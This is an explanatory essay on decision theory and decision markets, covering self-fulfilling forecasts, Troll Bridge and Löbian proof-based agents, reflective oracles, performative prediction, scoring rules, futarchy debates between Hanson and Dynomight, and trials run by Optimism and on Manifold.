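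This has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast of 0.65 makes the probability about 0.66, and a forecast of 0.55 makes it about 0.54. A newspaper that starts near 0.6 and keeps correcting its forecasts will therefore drift toward 0.9 or 0.1. *FixDT* calls points like 0.6 repulsive and points like 0.1 and 0.9 attractive, and suggests that an agent can learn only the attractive ones. Unfortunately, an attractive fixed point can be much worse than a repulsive one.

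The post discusses shifting beliefs toward good outcomes, for example by having a news network forecast 10% fewer bank runs than it expects. But viewers who notice the bias can add the 10% back, and the network is no longer reporting the probabilities it believes. The robot's motor could make the correction instead, but it would need information about which outcomes are good, so it would be doing the job of a decision theory.

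Chance may eventually move a group of learners from one fixed point to another. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which an event's probability depends on the average belief of many agents. The agents learn from what happens, discount old evidence at a rate λ, and occasionally make errors or are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs. Their average belief seems to settle at one fixed point, but sudden reversals occur at a rate of roughly λe^(−A/λ), where A is a constant. If A is 1, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the rate from about one reversal in 220,000 periods to one in ten billion, so a group with a long memory could be stuck for a very long time. An agent that stays off the bridge is in a worse position than the agents in the model, who at least see whether the event happens.

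### Why the proof-based agent has only one solution

A proof-based agent's action also depends on itself, since the agent acts on proofs about what it will do, but in this case the circular dependence has exactly one solution. In general, if the sentence p appears in a formula F(p) only inside □, the symbol for "PA proves", then some sentence B that doesn't contain p satisfies B ↔ F(B), and any two sentences that satisfy it are provably equivalent. D. de Jongh and G. Sambin independently proved this in 1975, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the main "modal" result about provability logic.

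The theorem applies because the agent considers its action only through what PA proves about it. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* starts with an agent that acts if and only if PA proves that acting leads to a good outcome, written A ↔ □(A → O). If the outcome is good exactly when the agent acts, the solution is that it acts. If the outcome is good exactly when it doesn't act, the solution is A ↔ □⊥, so the agent doesn't act unless PA is inconsistent.

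At the original Troll Bridge, crossing pays 10 only if PA is consistent. Let C be "the agent crosses". The agent's first test is whether PA proves that crossing yields 10. Its later tests make no difference, because PA proves that crossing yields 0 only if it refutes C, and the first test then succeeds as well. The agent's code therefore reduces to

C ↔ □(C → ¬□⊥).

Eisenstat's two-line agent has code of the same form. By the theorem, the only solution is again C ↔ □⊥, so the agent takes the risky action if PA is inconsistent and otherwise stays.

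Löb's theorem explains the difference from the market. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability, p ↔ □p. Löb showed that PA proves every such sentence, even though the equivalence alone seems to allow p to be either true and provable or false and unprovable, much as the price at the bridge could be either 1 or 0. Similarly, once PA proves that a proof of "crossing yields −10" would make that statement true, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves crossing leads to the explosion. No such theorem determines which of two self-supporting prices a market reaches, so the price depends on which traders start with the most money.

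Having only one solution doesn't make it a good one. If we swap the agent's first two tests, as in the earlier section on the logical Troll Bridge, it crosses only if PA doesn't prove that it will:

C ↔ ¬□C ∧ □(C → ¬□⊥).

The only solution is now C ↔ ¬□⊥, so the agent crosses if PA is consistent. The theorem guarantees that each program has a definite answer, but different programs can give opposite answers to the same problem.

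### When no price is right

Prices can also have no fixed point. Suppose an agent prices bets on whether $10 is behind each of two doors, then opens the door with the higher price, or the left one if the prices are equal. A predictor reads the prices beforehand and puts the $10 behind the other door. Someone then opens both doors, so bets on both are settled. If the left door's price is at least as high as the right door's, the money is on the right, so the correct prices are 0 for the left and 1 for the right. If the right door's price is higher, the money is on the left, so the correct prices are 1 for the left and 0 for the right. In both cases, the correct prices favor the door the agent didn't choose, so they can't be the prices the predictor read.

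The chicken rule creates the same difficulty by design. Suppose an agent expects crossing to be bad. Under the rule, it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of 0 and stays if it assigns any higher probability, so no probability it could assign is accurate. The agents in the earlier sections avoid a contradiction because their probabilities only have to be consistent with logic, which leaves crossing with a small positive probability.

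Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the result varies continuously with the price. Logical induction uses the theorem this way to show that market-clearing prices exist. But an agent that always takes the better-looking action switches abruptly when the ranking of the actions changes, so the result can jump and the theorem no longer guarantees a fixed point.

Randomizing at a tie removes the need for continuous behavior. When the doors look equally good, the comparison returns "left" with probability s, and the agent and the predictor each run it separately. The predictor then fills the right door with probability s and the left with probability 1 − s. The doors are equally good if s is 1/2, so a price of 0.50 for each is correct. If the right door's prize were $30 instead of $10, the left door would be worth 10(1 − s) dollars and the right door 30s dollars. Both are worth $7.50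 when s is 1/4. The agent randomizes only at an exact tie, with whatever probability preserves the tie.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers this kind of rule, which allows a set of responses instead of a single one. In a finite number of dimensions, it needs a closed, bounded and convex set of possible prices and three conditions on the responses:

- At least one response is allowed at every price.
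- If two responses are allowed at some price, so is every mixture of them.
- If a sequence of prices approaches a limit, and the responses allowed at those prices approach a limit too, the limiting response is allowed at the limiting price.

The third condition is a weak form of continuity. If the agent goes right just below a tie and left just above it, both actions must be allowed at the tie, and the second condition then requires that every mixture of them be allowed too. Neither the agent nor the predictor may treat an exact tie as a special case with its own fixed response.

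*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem to let programs reason about each other without contradiction. Its motivating example is Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, one of them always has a reason to switch.

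A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?" The program M may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program asks whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes half the time, because the program then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5 and either answer is allowed.

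The chicken rule doesn't work here because the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold. Suppose an agent asks whether its probability of crossing is greater than 0 and crosses exactly when the answer is no. If the oracle ever answered no, the probability would be positive, so the answer would have to be yes. The oracle therefore always answers yes, and the agent never crosses. That answer is allowed because the probability is exactly 0, which is the threshold. The agent is certain not to cross, but its test doesn't detect this. A troll that used the oracle to check whether P(cross) = 0 could miss it for the same reason.

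Agents that share a reflective oracle and maximize expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. If a game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, knowing that the players share a reflective oracle therefore isn't enough to predict which one they will play. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that a program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but describes the assumption that all players use the same one as hard to justify.

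Reflective oracles don't supply counterfactuals either. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a program that gives the result of each possible action, which in their example replaces the agent's output and leaves the rest of the world alone. The oracle only works out the consequences of that program. The programmer has to decide whether a copy's action should change along with the agent's.

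### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to agents that read their own code. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Prices in real markets may also influence the outcomes they forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a candidate's rising price in a prediction market can change how donors and journalists behave, but could also lower turnout among supporters who think the race is won. This effect is hard to measure because the same people are reacting to polls and news.

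Machine learning researchers call a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes two goals for a model whose predictions affect its data. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would produce itself.

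Retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too strongly to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data react, γ how sharply the loss curves, and β how smooth it is. For a forecast of a single number with squared error, this means the outcome must move less than the forecast does. If a forecast of p makes the probability 0.2 + 0.5p, repeated corrections take a forecast of 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, approaching the only fixed point, 0.4. The bridge fails this condition because the right price there jumps from 0 to 1.

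A stable model can perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where stable models are arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss.

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't fix this. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting their true probability, but only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any such rule, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the fixed point even when the fixed point is unique, and that under fairly mild assumptions it almost always does.

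A version of their linear model shows why. Suppose a forecast of p makes an event's probability 0.4 + 0.4(p − 0.4), and the forecaster wants to minimize the expected squared error.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.232 |

The honest forecast is 0.40, but a forecast of 0.20 gets a better score. Forecasting 0.20 makes the event less likely, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. This improves the score more than the error of 0.12 worsens it.

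The paper also gives an upper limit on such errors. For two outcomes and squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most L times the forecast's distance from 1/2, where L is the most the probability can change per unit change in the forecast. Here the limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the actual error. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

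For two outcomes, other scoring rules can make the error as small as we like if we know L, but they need very uneven stakes, such as paying millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this, and for small L the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to L. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoid this in a model where the user can audit forecasts.

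Forecasters are more honest if they treat the outcome's probability as unaffected by their forecasts, as they would if each had little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when every trader in a prediction market is small, equilibrium prices are close to fixed points. But when there are several fixed points, a forecaster can honestly report any of them. In the bank example, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank safe.

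### Which "would" does a fixed point describe?

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries that a forecasting system could pursue its own goals by choosing between fixed points. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities instead of one. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted and acted on some part of it. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees a smallest such set. The theorem applies because a larger set allows more reactions, and it doesn't require continuity. The smallest set can omit some self-fulfilling forecasts, but a variant includes them all. For the bank, that variant would contain 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

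This leaves the choice to the reader instead of the forecaster. An agent at the bridge is both, so even if it concludes that the right price could be 0 or 1, it still has to cross or stay.

Another proposal is to forecast the outcome separately for each action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2. A forecast above 1/2 leads to distancing, which prevents the cases, and any other forecast leads to many cases, so no single number is correct. Separate forecasts of many cases without distancing and few with it are correct whatever the government does.

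Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about every action that might be taken after the forecast, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that will not be taken. For the pessimist at the bridge, any forecast about crossing can be observationally correct if it keeps the agent from crossing. But a price of 0.30, for instance, is not counterfactually correct, because the bridge would certainly explode if this agent crossed.

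It has been proved that a causal graph guarantees a correct conditional forecast only if, according to the graph, the forecast gives no further information about the outcome once we know the action. This condition holds in the Covid-19 example, where the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision. It fails at Troll Bridge because the troll also checks why the agent crossed. Each of the forecasts "crossing yields 10" and "crossing yields −10" is then fully correct for an agent that believes it.

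The pessimist's forecast is correct on the second test because the test changes the agent's action and keeps its expectation fixed. If we instead suppose that the agent crosses because it has come to expect 10, the bridge holds. Both suppositions describe the same agent crossing the same bridge, and requiring self-consistent beliefs doesn't determine which one the agent should use when it decides.

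## Decision markets and their incentives

The agent at the bridge acts on prices from a market inside its own program. In 1996, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organizations base decisions on similar markets with human traders. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he still expects this proposal to have more impact than any of his other ideas. In a decision market, people trade contracts on an outcome separately for each option. The decision-maker takes the option with the best price, and the market refunds all trades on the others. Hanson calls the system futarchy when a government uses it. Voters would decide what they want, and markets would pick the policies most likely to achieve it.

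In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager who can hire developer A or B. One market prices the chance that A would finish on time, conditional on the manager hiring A, and another does the same for B. If the prices are 0.60 and 0.80, the manager hires B, and everyone who traded on A gets their money back.

### What a choice reveals

A contract conditional on an option pays according to what happens if the decision-maker takes that option. Its price therefore reflects what the choice would reveal as well as what it would cause.

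Suppose a company's chair may fire the chief executive. A replacement would add $10 to the share price in any circumstances. Traders think there is a 20% chance that the chair has a grudge against the chief executive and will damage the company, which would lower the share price by $100. A chair with a grudge fires the chief executive 80% of the time, and a chair without one 20% of the time.

| | No grudge | Grudge | Price conditional on the choice |
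|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chief executive | $300 | $200 | $294 |
| Fire the chief executive | $310 | $210 | $260 |

Half of all firings come from a chair with a grudge (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, against 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), so the price conditional on firing is $260, halfway between $310 and $210. The chair has a grudge in only about 6% of the cases where the chief executive stays. The prices therefore make firing look $34 worse than keeping the chief executive, although firing is $10 better whether or not the chair has a grudge. The traders are pricing the contract correctly, and even those who use causal decision theory for their own choices have to price it this way because of how it pays.

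The example adapts a story from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight. Dynomight's earlier essay *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) compared conditional markets to observational studies. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and healthier in other ways. A market on a stranger's death, conditional on high vitamin D, should reflect those differences even if the vitamin does nothing. The forum post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) had already described a society that uses futarchy and makes the wrong decision for this reason.

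The problem also affects estimates from real markets. *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) infers from election prices that one candidate, Platner, was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The calculation compares changes in the party's price with changes in the chance that Platner would drop out. It assumes, as the article acknowledges, that the news behind those changes did not affect the party's prospects in any other way. The article recommends trading the two conditional contracts directly. Traders' conditional beliefs would then not have to be inferred, but the contract prices would still include any harm to the party from a scandal that could make Platner drop out.

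### When the price makes the decision

If the company committed to following the market, the chair's motives would no longer affect the choice. Dynomight argues that the prices would still be wrong, because the market's decision also carries information.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, and you think these are equally likely, so your overall chance of heads is 40%. Someone sells you a contract that pays $1 for heads, but they will flip the coin only if the contract's final price is above 50 cents. Otherwise they refund you. If you expect the other traders to find out which kind of coin it is, it makes sense to pay up to 60 cents, because they will push the price above 50 cents only for the better coin, and you get a refund if it's the worse one.

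The ranking of two options can go wrong in the same way. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. After trading ends, someone flips whichever coin has the higher price. Coin A is slightly better given what you know, but you may want to pay more for coin B because other traders might discover which way it lands. A contract on B is worth more than 60 cents if the market is only about 4% more likely to choose B when it always lands heads than when it always lands tails.

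Nate Soares, one of the researchers who studied proof-based agents, replied that this reasoning works only for traders whose orders don't change the decision. Suppose a trader thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads and accidentally pushes its price from 40 cents to 51 cents just before the market closes. The trader should sell rather than conclude that somebody has found out the coin is good. Whoever pushes an option into first place therefore has to believe it is worth the price. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable as estimates, but the market can still choose the best option.

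Dynomight grants that a trader who knows they are trading last should bid what they believe. But if only the last trades are reliable, everyone has a reason to wait until the final second. Dynomight also doubts that a price set by many people with different beliefs can be analyzed as if one trader's bid had decided it.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices can be badly biased, but only when three things happen in a particular order: traders set the prices, new information comes out, and then someone decides. Suppose everyone learns the truth about coin B a day before the market closes. Until then, traders know that B will almost certainly be flipped only if it always lands heads. If the market still chooses the wrong coin 5% of the time, the early price of B should be

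0.59 × 0.95 / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) ≈ 0.96.

By the time the market closes, the price reflects the news and is no longer biased. Dynomight answers with a version where nobody knows when the market will close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B, so the two events are equally likely to come first. If the market always flips B unless B turns out to be the tails coin, the chance that it flips B is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795. The chance that it flips B and gets heads is 0.59, so the price is 0.59/0.795, or about 0.74.

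Choosing B over A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss can be larger. If B had a 45% chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would give a price of 0.45/0.725, or about 0.62, and the market would still choose B over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

Hanson's solution is to hold a separate market just before each possible moment of decision, with "wait" as a third option. If the truth about coin B, the 45% coin, will come out before the final choice, waiting gives heads with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.78. Traders should then price waiting above flipping either coin now. Coin B is no longer overpriced, because the price for flipping it now can't reflect news that arrives later.

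### When a well-informed decision-maker closes the gap

According to Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, conditional prices differ from causal estimates only when the decision uses information that the prices don't contain. He recommends letting the market decide directly, or letting decision-makers trade so that their knowledge enters the price. He also recommends making the moment of decision clear to everyone.

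The chair example shows why this would work. If the chair's motives become public before trading ends, the prices are $310 for firing and $300 for not firing if there is no grudge, or $210 and $200 if there is one. Firing is $10 better in both cases. This resembles the tickle defense of evidential decision theory, since a choice gives no further evidence about a motive that everyone already knows. A well-informed decision-maker who keeps quiet widens the gap, because traders then learn something new from every choice.

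Another obstacle, besides secrecy, is that an event nobody in the company controls, such as a hostile takeover, might both remove the chief executive and lower the share price. Hanson proposes making the contract conditional on the board approving the dismissal. This helps only if the board is still in charge when the decision has to be made.

Dynomight asked Hanson whether market prices converge to causal estimates. Hanson replied that they converge to whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that decision-makers should use the same one. An evidential decision theorist could accept this, but a causal decision theorist would first want to know that this estimate agrees with the causal one. Hanson's precautions are meant to ensure that they agree.

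Changing the payout formula can't replace these precautions. Dynomight proves that no formula makes traders always bid their true beliefs if the market refunds every trade when the final price is below a threshold. Suppose two traders both think the price has a 50% chance of ending above the threshold, and that the coin would then have a 60% chance of landing heads. If the price ends below it, one trader puts the chance of heads at 20% and the other at 40%. Their overall estimates are 40% and 50%, but a contract is worth the same to both because they disagree only about the case where they get refunds.

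A commenter pointed out that a market choosing between two options has a second set of contracts, which pays when the first option isn't chosen. The theorem therefore shows that a single conditional price needn't match a trader's overall belief, but not that comparing the two prices leads to the wrong choice.

### Why choosing the best price can reward lying

So far, the traders have reported honestly. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that a trader can profit by misreporting if the decision-maker always chooses the option with the best price. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes their result as showing that even a fully informed trader with no outside interest in the decision may gain by getting a worse option chosen. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the two developers.

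The prices are 60% for A and 80% for B, but an expert knows that the right figures are 70% and 80%. Suppose the manager pays each expert $1,000 times the reduction they make in the forecast's squared error. Moving the forecast for A from 60% to 70% then earns the expert 1,000 × 0.1² = $10 on average.

If the expert is honest, the manager hires B. The expert then earns nothing, because the correction to A's forecast goes unpaid and B's forecast hasn't changed. But the expert could also lower B's forecast to 65%. The manager would then hire A, the expert would expect to earn $10, and nobody would check the false forecast. The project's chance of finishing on time would fall from 80% to 70%.

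The payment works well in an ordinary prediction market, where every forecast is eventually scored. Here, the expert's reports also determine which forecast is scored. Chen and colleagues extend Othman and Sandholm's result to every rule that sometimes gives an option zero probability. If the manager will certainly not hire A, two experts who disagree only about A expect the same payment from any given report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a strict incentive to report what they believe.

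### Scaling the payments

The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each payment by the probability of the option the manager took. For example, the manager might hire the higher-rated developer with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05.

An honest expert's correction to A's forecast is worth $10 before scaling. The manager hires A with probability 0.05 and then pays 10/0.05 = $200 on average, so the expert expects 0.05 × $200 = $10 from the correction. If the expert lowers B's forecast to 65%, the manager is more likely to hire A, but a smaller multiplier offsets this and the correction is still worth $10. The false forecast about B costs the expert 1,000 × 0.15² = $22.50 on average, for an expected net loss of $12.50.

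| The manager's rule | Honest expert expects | Lying expert expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the higher-rated developer | $0 | $10 |
| Hire the other one 5% of the time, ordinary payments | $0.50 | $8.38 |
| Hire the other one 5% of the time, scaled payments | $10 | −$12.50 |

The middle row shows that random choice isn't enough without the scaling. When both are used, the probability of each option cancels out of the expert's calculation, so the expert has no reason to influence the choice.

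The drawback is that the manager sometimes hires the slower developer, which lowers the project's true chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79.5%. Actual payments can also be far larger than the average. If the manager hires A and A finishes on time, the expert earns $70 on the correction before scaling and $1,400 after it. If A is late, the expert owes $130 before scaling and $2,600 after it.

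A manager who can afford to pay at most $1,400 must therefore give A at least a 5% chance. Cutting that chance to 0.1% would raise the maximum payment to $70,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit if some option's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. They also doubt that a manager's promise to choose at random is credible, since the manager will know which developer is better when it is time to choose.

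The guarantee covers only an expert who forecasts once. Someone who forecasts several times might mislead the others first and profit from correcting them later. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how people can trade contracts instead of submitting probabilities and still have the same expected payoffs. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adds a form of insurance that moves the risk of very large payments to a third party. Both designs still require the decision maker to take every option some of the time.

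To limit the harm from random decisions, Hanson suggests randomizing only a small share of them. A decision-maker could roll two dice and, only if both show a one, let a coin decide whether to change the policy. Prices conditional on both that roll and the coin's result would be free of selection effects, but a bet on either choice would have only a 1 in 72 chance of taking effect. He also proposes rejecting at random about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept, because blocking a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This should improve estimates of what would happen if a proposal were not adopted. Hanson acknowledges that the price conditional on adoption could still be biased.

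### Paying for a recommendation

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision-maker who never randomizes and always follows an expert's advice. They ask what payments would make the expert recommend the best option and also predict its result honestly.

Paying an expert for accurate predictions doesn't ensure that they recommend the best option, because a worse option may be easier to predict. Suppose the best option could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad option leads to one terrible outcome for certain. Under a standard quadratic score, an honest prediction earns 0.1 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so the expert earns more by recommending the bad option.

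Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, the payment can strictly reward the expert for revealing the recommended option's expected utility but nothing else about the outcome. Suitable payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. For example, the manager could offer 1,000 shares that each pay $1 if the project finishes on time, at prices rising evenly from $0 to $1.

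- If the expert recommends B, each share is worth $0.80 on average. The expert buys the cheapest 800 for $320, and they are worth $640, for a profit of $320.
- If the expert recommends A, each share is worth $0.70. The expert buys 700 for $245, and they are worth $490, for a profit of $245.

The expert recommends B, and the manager can infer the 80% estimate from the number of shares. The manager doesn't learn what the expert thinks of A, except that it is no better than B.

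Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, nobody should be able to sell shares short, since a short-seller gains when the project goes badly. This removes one way for pessimists in a market to correct a price that is too high. The approach produces a good recommendation without random choices, but it does not price the options that the manager rejects.

### Markets that people have run

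In 2025, the blockchain network Optimism ran a futarchy trial alongside its usual grants committee. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, each method chose five projects to receive 100,000 of the network's OP tokens, with the goal of increasing the value of the assets users had deposited in the projects' applications. Traders used play money to bet on how much this value would increase for each project between March 20 and June 12 if it received the grant. The futarchy grants went to the five projects, out of 23 candidates, with the highest forecasts.

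The market's choices gained more than the committee's, but Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to one unusually successful project, Balancer & Beets, which the committee had ranked just below its cutoff. According to a reply on Optimism's forum, the market forecast about $239 million and the actual gain was about $31 million, part of which may have come from changes in asset prices and exchange rates. Choosing the highest forecasts also tends to select the ones that are most over-optimistic, so some overestimate would be likely even if the forecasts were right on average.

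The trial tested forecasts about projects that received grants. It couldn't test the conditional prices of projects the market rejected, because nobody saw how those projects would have performed with a grant from the market. The trial also didn't show that the grants caused the winners' growth. Optimism studied that question separately by comparing projects just above a cutoff with projects just below it.

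A smaller experiment in 2025 did test the conditional prices. Bolton Bailey set up Dynomight's two-coin market on Manifold, a play-money site, and promised to reveal the nature of coin B a day before closing. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of B soon rose to about 90%, although everyone knew that its chance of heads was 59%. That price would be right if traders expected the market to choose the wrong coin about 14% of the time. Another user tried to correct the gap by adding derivative markets, but failed. Dynomight accepts that by the close, the prices did reflect what each coin would do. The experiment therefore supports Dynomight's view of early prices and Hanson's view of the order of events.

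In another Manifold experiment, traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user named Tumbles. Each round had a conditional market for each of the three moves, and the traders' side played the move with the highest price. The traders won the match 4–3, even though Tumbles chose each move before trading began and could bet early in each round with that knowledge. Still, a side that chose its moves at random would win such a match half the time.

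The forum post *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* covers markets on the results of randomized trials that its author planned to run on themselves. The author ran two of the trials, one on a time-management method and one on vitamin D. The markets' logarithmic scores were −0.326 and −0.333, where 0 would be perfect. The trials dealt with confounding by randomizing the treatment, so the scores show how well people forecast a trial's result, but not whether a refunded conditional price measures the effect of a choice.

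Other projects are at an earlier stage. Velora's *PIP-72* proposes a non-binding trial with $50,000 of liquidity, in which people would trade a token's price conditional on a proposal passing or failing. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* warns that a proposal's writer may be able to raise the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating corresponding value. The defenses it suggests include human reviewers, which would make decision markets less automatic than their supporters hoped. The evidence is too limited to show that decision markets choose better than committees do.

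### The bridge that nobody crosses

If everyone knows that the agent will stay off the bridge, human traders, like the traders in the agent's own market, have no reason to correct the price of crossing, because their bets will be refunded. A small chance of crossing might not change that. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader is sure it's worth 80, a gain of 60%. If there is a 5% chance that the bet will stand, the expected return is 0.05 × 60% = 3%, and the trader could earn more in a year from a savings account that pays 4%.

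Soares's argument offers one way out. Suppose the troll leaves the agent alone if it crosses because the price favors crossing, and a contract that pays $1 for a safe crossing is stuck at 0.30. A trader with enough money can buy contracts until the price is just above 0.50. The agent then crosses safely, and the trader profits by making the belief that crossing is safe true, much as Diffractor's enforcer does. This strategy depends on a similar cap on the orders of sellers who have a proof.

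Chen and colleagues' remedy would keep testing the price by making the agent cross at random in, say, 1% of rounds and multiplying the payments in those rounds by 100. This is reasonable for the two developers, because a developer's speed doesn't depend on whether the manager chose by lottery. The assumption fails for the troll that punishes exploration, because every random crossing ends in an explosion. Traders who predicted an explosion collect the enlarged payments. They report honestly, but they are forecasting the result of a random crossing, and the agent needs to know what would happen if it crossed deliberately.

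Hanson's version avoids that troll because it uses randomness only to block accepted options. An agent that normally crosses would stay in 5% of rounds, but would never cross because of a random draw. If the market starts out rejecting the bridge, however, no random draw can cause a crossing, so the price of crossing remains untested.

An expert with shares in the agent's success doesn't need a market for the refused option. If they believe a deliberate crossing would be safe, they gain by recommending it. But an expert who accepts the Löbian proof, and forms expectations by supposing the agent crosses, will honestly recommend staying. A scoring rule can reward experts for reporting their counterfactual beliefs, but they need some other way to form those beliefs.
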